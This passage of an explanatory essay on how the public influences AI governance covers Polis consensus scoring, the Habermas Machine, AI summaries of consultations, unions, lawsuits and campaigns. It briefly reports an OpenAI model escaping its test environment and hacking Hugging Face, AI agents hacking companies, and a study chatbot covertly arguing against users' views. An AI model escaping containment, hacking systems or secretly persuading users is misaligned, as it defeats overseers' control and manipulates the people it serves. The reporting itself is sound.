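| Statement Y | 70% agree | 65% agree | 69% agree | 0.455 |

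X has 70 more supporters, but Y ranks first by a wide margin. The formula reflects a value judgement that acceptance across groups matters more than total support. One more supporter of Y in the small group would raise its score about four times as much as one more in the large group.

The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, intends this. Its *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the measure should counter "tyranny of the majority", and that one small group united against a statement can keep that statement's score low. Whether that is fair depends on who is in the small group. The formula gives the 200 the same protection whether they are benefit claimants who oppose a fraud-detection system and have the most to lose, or AI company employees who oppose a safety rule that nearly everyone else wants. *Computing Consensus* (2026) argues that the technologists who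 promise to save democracy with such software are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) points out another, less obvious effect of multiplying. Suppose 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of them support a statement. If 60% of each group agrees, the product is 0.36. If all 30 people in the small group agree but only 30 of the other 70 do, the product rises to 0.43. Polis can therefore rank a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support above one with a majority in both groups. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in Libya, scores a statement by its support in the least favourable group, so it would rank the evenly supported statement higher.

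Both scores depend on how the groups are drawn. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis method to data in which voters in the 2007 French presidential election had marked every candidate they approved of. François Bayrou, a centrist with 47% approval, came 11th out of 12 under Polis. He came first on the researchers' own measures, which divide voters by their opinion of each candidate in turn and average the results.

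When Blair and colleagues deleted votes at random, the Polis ranking became noticeably less accurate once fewer than half were left. In the Polis datasets they looked at, people had cast a median of 15.5% of the possible votes. Results from an election may not carry over to a policy discussion, and the researchers were testing a rival to their own measures. Still, an organiser should be wary of reading much into the difference between a statement ranked third and one ranked eighth.

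### Choices by programmers and organisers

In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis discussions, nearly all with at least 100 participants. Of the discussions with a recorded number of opinion groups, three-quarters ended with two. When he recalculated the number from the final votes, he got a different result in 42 of 112 cases. Polis starts each calculation from the previous result, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Neither result is necessarily wrong, but a finding that the public is split into two camps may be partly due to how the software calculates groups.

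Polis can report at most five opinion groups, and this upper limit may matter too. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) mentions that a discussion of AI regulation on vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, produced five groups.

Organisers also have a lot of influence. They typically wrote 23 statements before a discussion opened. Across all the discussions Gelauff could classify, they rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, though the rate in the typical discussion was much lower. Many of the rejected statements were presumably duplicates or off-topic, but Polis doesn't tell participants what happened to their statements.

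The order of the statements matters because most people leave before the end. In discussions that stayed open to new statements, the typical participant voted on 15% of those available. Polis is more likely to show statements that earlier participants agreed with. After ten votes, a statement that everybody supported has 121 times the priority of one that everybody opposed, other things being equal. An unwelcome criticism may therefore disappear after a few people have seen it. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug gave every statement the same priority, and Gelauff could discover this only because the code is public.

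The typical first visit lasted about four minutes, so Polis is closer to a survey that participants help to write than to deliberation. It can still be useful, because the votes give some idea of who shares a participant's concern. But Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, finds almost no research on which algorithms such platforms should use, even though governments already rely on the platforms. More than 18,000 people took part in a national Polis consultation in Finland in 2024.

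Gelauff cites one of the few direct comparisons, a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) that showed summaries from different methods to a nationally representative sample. People felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by the one from Polis.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis ranks statements that people have written. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, instead writes a joint statement for the group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

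Members of a group first wrote down their opinions on a social or political question. A language model turned these into several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how strongly each member would endorse each one. A voting rule then used the predictions to pick the statement with the broadest appeal. Members criticised it, and the system revised it in response.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom across a series of studies, so each comparison involved fewer people. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, whereas people who had only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. The revised statements included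 points from dissenters as well as the majority's view.

This is good evidence that a language model can draft a statement that people with different opinions will accept. Its lead over human mediators was modest, though, and the system was trained to win approval, which is what the comparison measured. Human mediators also do things the experiment didn't test, such as noticing that someone has stopped talking. The model behind the system, Chinchilla, was already old when the results came out, so a current model would probably write better statements.

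Much of the criticism since then concerns the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a 2025 argument by Volpe that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never thought discussion should be organised to produce it. People may have good reasons to keep disagreeing. If residents near a data centre want it closed and everyone else wants it open, a statement that "all sides value responsible development" would get plenty of approval without settling whether to close it.

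*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) offers a partial answer. It defines common ground as what people will accept for the purposes of a conversation, which need not be what they deeply believe. It also suggests using the system to describe disagreement, in the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and leaving Y to a vote or a negotiation. For decisions about AI safety, such descriptions would often be more useful than statements of common ground, because an official who has to set a limit on risk needs to know what people disagree about and how many are on each side.

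Using AI may also discourage some people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, and AI sceptics were especially reluctant. The participants hadn't seen any of the AI's work, and some might have changed their minds if they had. But losing the sceptics would seriously bias a discussion about AI itself, and a fair summary of the remaining participants' views could not correct that.

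### Summaries of consultation responses

Governments also use AI for the simpler task of reading what people send them. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) examines 50 uses of AI in public participation from 22 countries. Text analysis was the most common, with 15 cases, followed by chatbots with nine and translation with eight, according to a short version with the same title by Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), the foundation that co-financed the work. Of the 50, 32 were pilots or one-off projects. The OECD found the cases through desk research, so the figures don't show how common each use is overall.

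Some of these tools make it easier to take part. The European Union let people contribute to its Conference on the Future of Europe in any of its 24 official languages, with the help of automatic translation. The Swiss city of Lugano used speech recognition to collect about 2,500 spoken contributions on self-driving vehicles, which helps people who would struggle with a form. But the OECD warns that a comment in a language AI handles poorly may lose more of its meaning before it reaches an official.

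The main argument for automatic summaries is that they save staff time. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and one with 30,000 responses can take 25 analysts three months. Council staff in Cambridge estimated that an AI tool halved the time they needed to analyse written comments on neighbourhood design.

The British government's AI unit has built a tool called Consult, which identifies themes in consultation responses and sorts the responses by theme. In 2025, the unit tried it on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult was good at identifying themes and sped up the review, but it had trouble detecting themes missing from its list, and the analysts wanted more control over some steps. The OECD reports an estimate that using Consult for every consultation would save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year. That is about £267 an hour, so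 the estimate either includes much more than analysts' pay or is optimistic.

The finding about missing themes is the important one for groups that officials seldom hear from. Suppose 60 of 30,000 responses describe the same fault in a benefits system. If the tool has no theme for that fault, it could put all 60 under "general complaints" and still sort 99.8% of the responses correctly. It would meet Canada's 90% accuracy target, but the minister might never learn of the fault.

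A human analyst can also overlook 60 responses, especially in the third month, and the OECD even credits Consult with reducing reviewers' bias. The OECD also warns that AI could silence minority views, or write consensus statements that offer only "central options", but there is no test of whether rare views survive. The Habermas Machine did keep dissenters' points, but in groups small enough for each opinion to be a sizeable part of the text, so it is weak evidence about a file of 30,000 responses.

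Officials could run the missing test cheaply by adding a few dozen invented responses that raise an unusual problem, running the tool, and checking whether the problem appears in the summary. They would remove the invented responses before anyone used the results. Repeating the test with responses in poor English or another language would show whose problems the tool tends to leave out.

Evidence on the quality of this software's results quickly becomes outdated. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) found that results suffered because language models could take in only a limited amount of text at once. Newer models can take in far more, but even after reading every response, they can still leave rare ones out of a two-page summary.

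### Simulated participants

All these tools still need people to write or vote. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Its answer is to give each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. The OECD also expects that people may one day use AI agents to present their chosen opinions in a consultation.

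A representative of this kind is based on a real person, who could correct it. A more radical idea is to ask a language model to answer as an imagined person would, such as a 60-year-old nurse in Leeds. Companies already buy simulated customers like this for market research, and the OECD thinks it highly plausible that simulated citizens will follow. It sees a possible use for them in representing future generations, who can't take part, but says governments should not treat them as a substitute for consulting the public.

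That is the right conclusion, particularly for under-engaged groups. A model can imitate people only as well as its training data describe them, and the groups that officials seldom ask often leave the least text behind. *The Economist* found that models also tend to understate how much moral views vary. To check a simulation of Kenyan data workers, a researcher would have to survey real ones, which would remove most of the saving.

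Simulated people are also unlikely to raise points that nobody has written down. For example, Jutta Treviranus's friend travelled backward in her wheelchair, but a simulated wheelchair user would probably have faced forward.

Even if a model could simulate people's opinions perfectly, using it would not make a decision more legitimate, because nobody would have listened to the people themselves. Simulations can still help test a questionnaire before real people see it, when mistakes do little harm.

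### Steering opinion

Software that helps people form a view can also push them towards one. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that participants may see some or all of the results while still voting, so they may follow the crowd. A language model that drafts statements or answers questions could influence participants more, because it can argue for a particular view.

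Two experiments from 2026 suggest how persuasive AI can be. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people. A chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

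Together, the results suggest that AI persuades well when people are paying attention to an argument, and badly when it slips remarks into conversations about something else. A public discussion is more like the first case, since people come to think about the subject and may spend hours on it. But a biased mediator would hide its purpose, as the chatbot did in the second case. Neither experiment tested a mediator, so its effect could be anywhere between the two figures. Even a small effect can decide a vote as close as Snohomish County's on replacing staff with AI.

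It is easier to change the record of people's opinions than to change the opinions themselves. Organisers can alter what a minister reads by rejecting awkward statements, and a model can do so by leaving a theme out of a summary. Participants in a live discussion may notice and object, but people who send comments to a consultation usually never see how the software classified their comments.

The danger is greater when the subject is AI, because the companies under discussion often make the models. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and Canada's officials used several AI companies' models to sort responses on their AI strategy. There is no sign that any of these models favoured its maker. Officials could check for this bias by giving the same responses to models from rival companies and having people read the responses on which the models disagree. This would miss any bias that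 all the models share.

Participants can catch some of the remaining errors if organisers show them the draft before it goes to anyone else. The Habermas Machine was designed to include this step, but OpenAI's 2025 exercise on the Model Spec left it out.

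## Campaigns, unions and local opposition

Consultations, citizens' assemblies and company exercises happen only if an organiser decides to hold them. People who aren't invited can still gain influence by making a decision slower, more expensive or less popular. Actors can refuse to work, parents can sue, and residents can fill a planning meeting.

### Contracts with AI clauses

Hollywood's actors went on strike for months in 2023, partly because they feared that studios would replace them with AI. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, bargained again in 2026. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that the studios said they did not intend to give a human role to a "synthetic performer" unless it would bring "significant additional value". A synthetic performer is a character that generative AI creates without copying a particular actor.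 The studios also agreed not to replace actors with their digital replicas during a strike, and to scan performers only for an "articulable business reason".

Voting ended on 4 June with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Turnout was 19.3% (*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*), so only about 18% of eligible members voted for the deal. Union leaders told reporters that the terms would keep the use of AI actors minimal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), while some members expected them to constrain the studios very little. The wording is loose enough for either side to be right, and arbitrators may have to settle what counts as significant value.

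If studios start using synthetic performers, the union will get notice and a chance to bargain, but it cannot strike over them until 2030. The studios had wanted a four-year contract instead of the usual three so that they would have longer without strikes. The actors won written limits on AI partly by agreeing not to strike, their strongest form of pressure, for those four years.

A much smaller group, seven employees of a bookshop in Washington, D.C., got stricter wording. Their contract says AI may enhance their work but cannot replace them. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* explains that their national union's staff supplied the clause, so the seven did not need their own AI expert. Their employer probably gave up less than the studios would have, since software can't yet run a bookshop.

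Unions have also bargained for limits on surveillance at work, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. The institute produced the brief with a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, which has an interest in promoting bargaining. Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and the others have no comparable way to get such limits.

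Google DeepMind staff in London hope to use union bargaining to influence what the company builds. Organisers want the right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that lets armies automate killing (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026). In May, two unions asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 staff (Fortune, 2026). Google declined but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). On 12 November, the unions applied to the government committee that can order a ballot. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a union official who called the talks a "box-ticking exercise" and a company spokesperson who said the company had acted in good faith.

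Even if staff win the ballot, British law will require Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The organisers would still have to persuade the company to discuss military contracts.

### Families in court

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an intense relationship and that the company had failed to protect him. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech covered its chatbots' output, but in May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. That November, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

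Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the change, because journalists and the Federal Trade Commission were also looking into chatbots' effects on children. But a lawsuit has an advantage over a consultation because the company has to answer it and a judge can order the company to hand over internal records. A settlement gives up much of that advantage, since the public may never see the records and no court decides whether the product was unsafe.

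The lawsuits also led legislators to hear from the families. Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Garcia supported a California bill on companion chatbots, which Governor Newsom signed a month later. Operators must now have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. When they know a user is a child, they must also remind that user at least every three hours that the chatbot is software. People injured by a violation can sue.

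Legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits from the bill, and some child-safety groups withdrew their support. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many of these chatbots away from children. Common Sense Media, a campaign group that had backed the stricter bill, then proposed a ballot measure. OpenAI filed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals. Although OpenAI had far more money, it chose to negotiate before anyone voted. The compromise also let the company help write rules for its own products.

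### Residents against data centres

An AI company needs land and power, and often a local permit, so a small community can obstruct a large project. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan with just over 2,000 residents, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre. Residents had objected to the loss of farmland and worried about their water and electricity bills. The developer and the landowners sued, claiming the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land.

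The board settled in October, allowing the developer to build in return for limits on noise and water use and about $14 million for fire services, farmland and other local purposes. OpenAI and Oracle soon announced that the site would be part of Stargate, their programme of giant data centres. The residents had influenced the terms but failed to stop the project, partly because the other side could better afford a long court case.

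The city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data centre called Project Blue in August 2025 after residents protested about its use of water and power. The developer changed the cooling system and pursued the project on land outside the city.

Local opposition extends well beyond these cases. According to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks it, opponents helped block $18 billion of American data center projects between May 2024 and March 2025 and delay another $46 billion. Of the elected officials who publicly opposed such projects, 55% were Republicans.

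None of this gave residents a say over the models that would run in the buildings. Campaigners who want slower AI development might welcome the delays, but companies can build elsewhere, including in places where residents have less power to object.

### Protesters and employees

In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race took place outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a crowd of between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly men and nearly all white. A crowd of that size could not threaten any company's business. The article gives "CEOs should commit to pause AI development if everyone else does too" as an example of the hedged demands at such protests.

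Petitions have attracted more people. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to AI Safety Newsletter, but no government adopted the ban. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, who worked for Presidents Obama and Biden; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

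Companies took a petition from their own staff more seriously than any other. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and reproduces an estimate of their share of each company's workforce that evening.

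| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The employee numbers come from LinkedIn, so the shares are rough. Signing may also have felt risky to some people. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a saved copy of an earlier list, in which 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

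But management supported the letter too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it, Fortune (2026) reported, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter badly understated the danger. Mowshowitz agrees that it was soft but argues that fewer people would have signed a stronger version.

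The employees also had leverage they did not use. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just fired, and he returned within days. Nobody threatened to resign over "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories won support from already sympathetic companies, but Trump has since rejected a slowdown.

### Which messages persuade whom

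Campaigners disagree about which messages will win public support. In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in every one.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality, mental health and extinction did worst, with extinction last overall. Extinction ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract puts it last in every group.

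Some groups favoured other themes. People aged 25 to 34 responded strongly to messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about children did especially well with women and people over 65, but people without children also ranked that theme second.

The method forces people to choose, so it ranks messages without measuring whether any of them would get someone to act. A message could come last and still persuade a lot of people. With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can also lower a whole theme's score. A line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality badly hurt the mental health score. Jobs, the winning theme, has a weakness too, because people in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about losing work but often thought it was their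 own responsibility to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to a danger with no precedent, though they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. The anti-nuclear movement is an obvious counterexample, since about a million people marched in New York in 1982 against weapons that could have ended civilisation. They reply that people then remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War.

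If that reply is right, a real incident should make catastrophic AI risk easier to believe, and newer focus groups suggest that it does. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of message tests in July and August 2026. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the groups stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

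Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds and gives no numbers for the effect, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But Seismic's survey predates the incident, and extinction might do better if someone repeated the survey now. Lawmakers have drawn on such incidents too. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the sponsors of three state laws, called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot".

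### What British campaigners think they lack

In 2025, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, interviewed about 30 people who worked on the subject, mainly in Britain, at organisations ranging from think tanks to grassroots campaigns. Almost every organisation wanted more advocacy aimed at the public. Interviewees thought politicians had little reason to act because voters who worried about AI rarely treated it as a priority.

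They also complained that the field had no hopeful message. Its opponents could talk about progress or beating China, while safety campaigners mostly described disasters. Some suggested arguing that safety is what makes AI's benefits possible.

Campaigners also coordinated poorly. They relied on group chats and informal meetings, so one organisation might pay for polling without knowing that another had already done it. Groups made incompatible demands, and one interviewee said this gave the government the impression that civil society could not agree on what it wanted, which made it easier for ministers to do nothing.

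The interviewees disagreed about a planned British AI bill. Some saw it as a rare opportunity, while others feared that it would use up political goodwill on weak rules or endanger the government's access to companies' models for testing. They already worked in AI safety, so they could describe what the field wanted from the public better than they could speak for the public.

### The dispute over a mass movement

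Several people Transformer interviewed want AI safety campaigners to ally with people who have other complaints about AI. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, argues that safety campaigners will never match the industry's money and so need allies with power of their own, including workers, customers and voters. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants them to "run full speed ahead" towards parents and opponents of data centres.

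Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. He also expects popular causes such as data-centre bans to draw attention away from severe risks.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help protect against catastrophes, but they warn that campaigns could stop at shallow measures. California's chatbot law included a right to sue but dropped the audits in an earlier version, and it did little about the dangers of frontier models. This gives some support to Leicht's worry about losing focus.

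McCoy's side can point to Engagious' first round, in which participants backed six policies, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may not need to convince anyone of the extinction risk to win support for rules that reduce it. But agreeing with a proposal in a focus group is easy, and the participants had just heard a script in its favour.

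Polarisation is a serious risk, as one of Transformer's readers pointed out, because a left-wing movement would have little influence on a Republican administration. Trippenbach and colleagues use environmental campaigning as an example of separate complaints, such as dirty air and threatened wildlife, merging into a lasting political cause. But climate change also became one of the most partisan subjects in American politics.

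AI has not yet become a partisan issue. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Republican governors, attorneys general from both parties, child-safety groups and Steve Bannon had all opposed it. Religious leaders have also spoken up, including the prominent evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who wrote to Trump that May to urge caution. The coalition might not have survived an attempt to write a federal law, because it is easier to agree on stopping a measure than on what should replace it. Engagious found that conservatives accepted particular safeguards more readily than "more regulation", which suggests a coalition should ask for specific measures.

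Violence became a pressing concern on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about extinction from AI and posted 34 messages on a public forum run by the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Sherman had earlier lost a job at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, after clips showed him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. He said he regretted the language.

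One suspect's case can't show that campaigning leads to violence. If his reported writings do explain the attack, his motive appears to have been fear of extinction, which experts had spread without any mass movement. A movement that also campaigns on jobs and children wouldn't obviously be more dangerous, though it would have more members to restrain. Organisers have a practical reason to prevent violence. In a study of American protests in the 1960s, the political scientist Omar Wasow found that nonviolent action helped the civil rights cause, while violent protests pushed some white voters towards the Republicans.

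Other research confirms that the size of a protest can matter. A study of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, compared places where it rained on the day of its April 2009 rallies with places that stayed dry. The dry places had larger rallies and cast more Republican votes the next year. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite a count of nearly 300 interest groups that historians credit with changing American policy since 1945, but the count leaves out groups that tried and failed.

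Most Americans already want more regulation of AI, though it is a low priority for them, so people who doubt that public engagement is the main constraint are partly right. Garcia and the residents of Saline Township were few, but they cared a great deal and had a particular court or board to address. In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to draft a federal law overriding state rules on AI, but told them to exempt state laws on child safety and most of those on data centres. Voters had organised on both subjects, though he may have had other reasons for the exemptions.

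A national movement for slower AI development would lack that kind of target, because no planning board can refuse permission to train a model and the president has already rejected a slowdown. The movement would have to start with demands that a legislature or a company can grant, such as compulsory testing.

### Who is still missing

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little to gain. The AI cases fit his argument fairly well. Actors already had a union. Residents near a proposed data centre live close together and know the date of the hearing. AI companies' employees are hard to replace, and some can speak to the chief executive in person. Bereaved parents have the public's sympathy and a claim that a court will hear.

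Data workers have a lot at stake too, but non-disclosure agreements and layers of contractors make it hard for them to organise. Moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union in 2023, but a contractor that improved their conditions could lose the work to a cheaper rival. People denied benefits by an algorithm are scattered and often don't know about one another. People in countries without a frontier AI company can protest to their governments, but those governments may have little influence over the companies that develop the AI.

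Recruitment based on Seismic's research might not reach them either. Trippenbach and colleagues used surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries to identify the two groups that would be easiest to mobilise. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" tend to be highly educated and already protest more than most, while "World Guardians" are relatively affluent and reliably vote. Yet the same surveys found that people on lower incomes were more worried about AI's harms. A campaign that focused on the two groups would grow faster, but mainly by adding people who already make their views known by voting or protesting.

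People who try to join may not feel welcome. Two of Transformer's readers described AI safety organisations as hostile to outsiders, and one said that newcomers who don't share the belief in doom are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". Two anonymous comments are weak evidence, but organisations that want allies could easily ask people who left whether they felt the same way. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a programme that trains people to make videos about AI safety, doubts that a movement without people like him would know how they feel or find solutions that benefit them.
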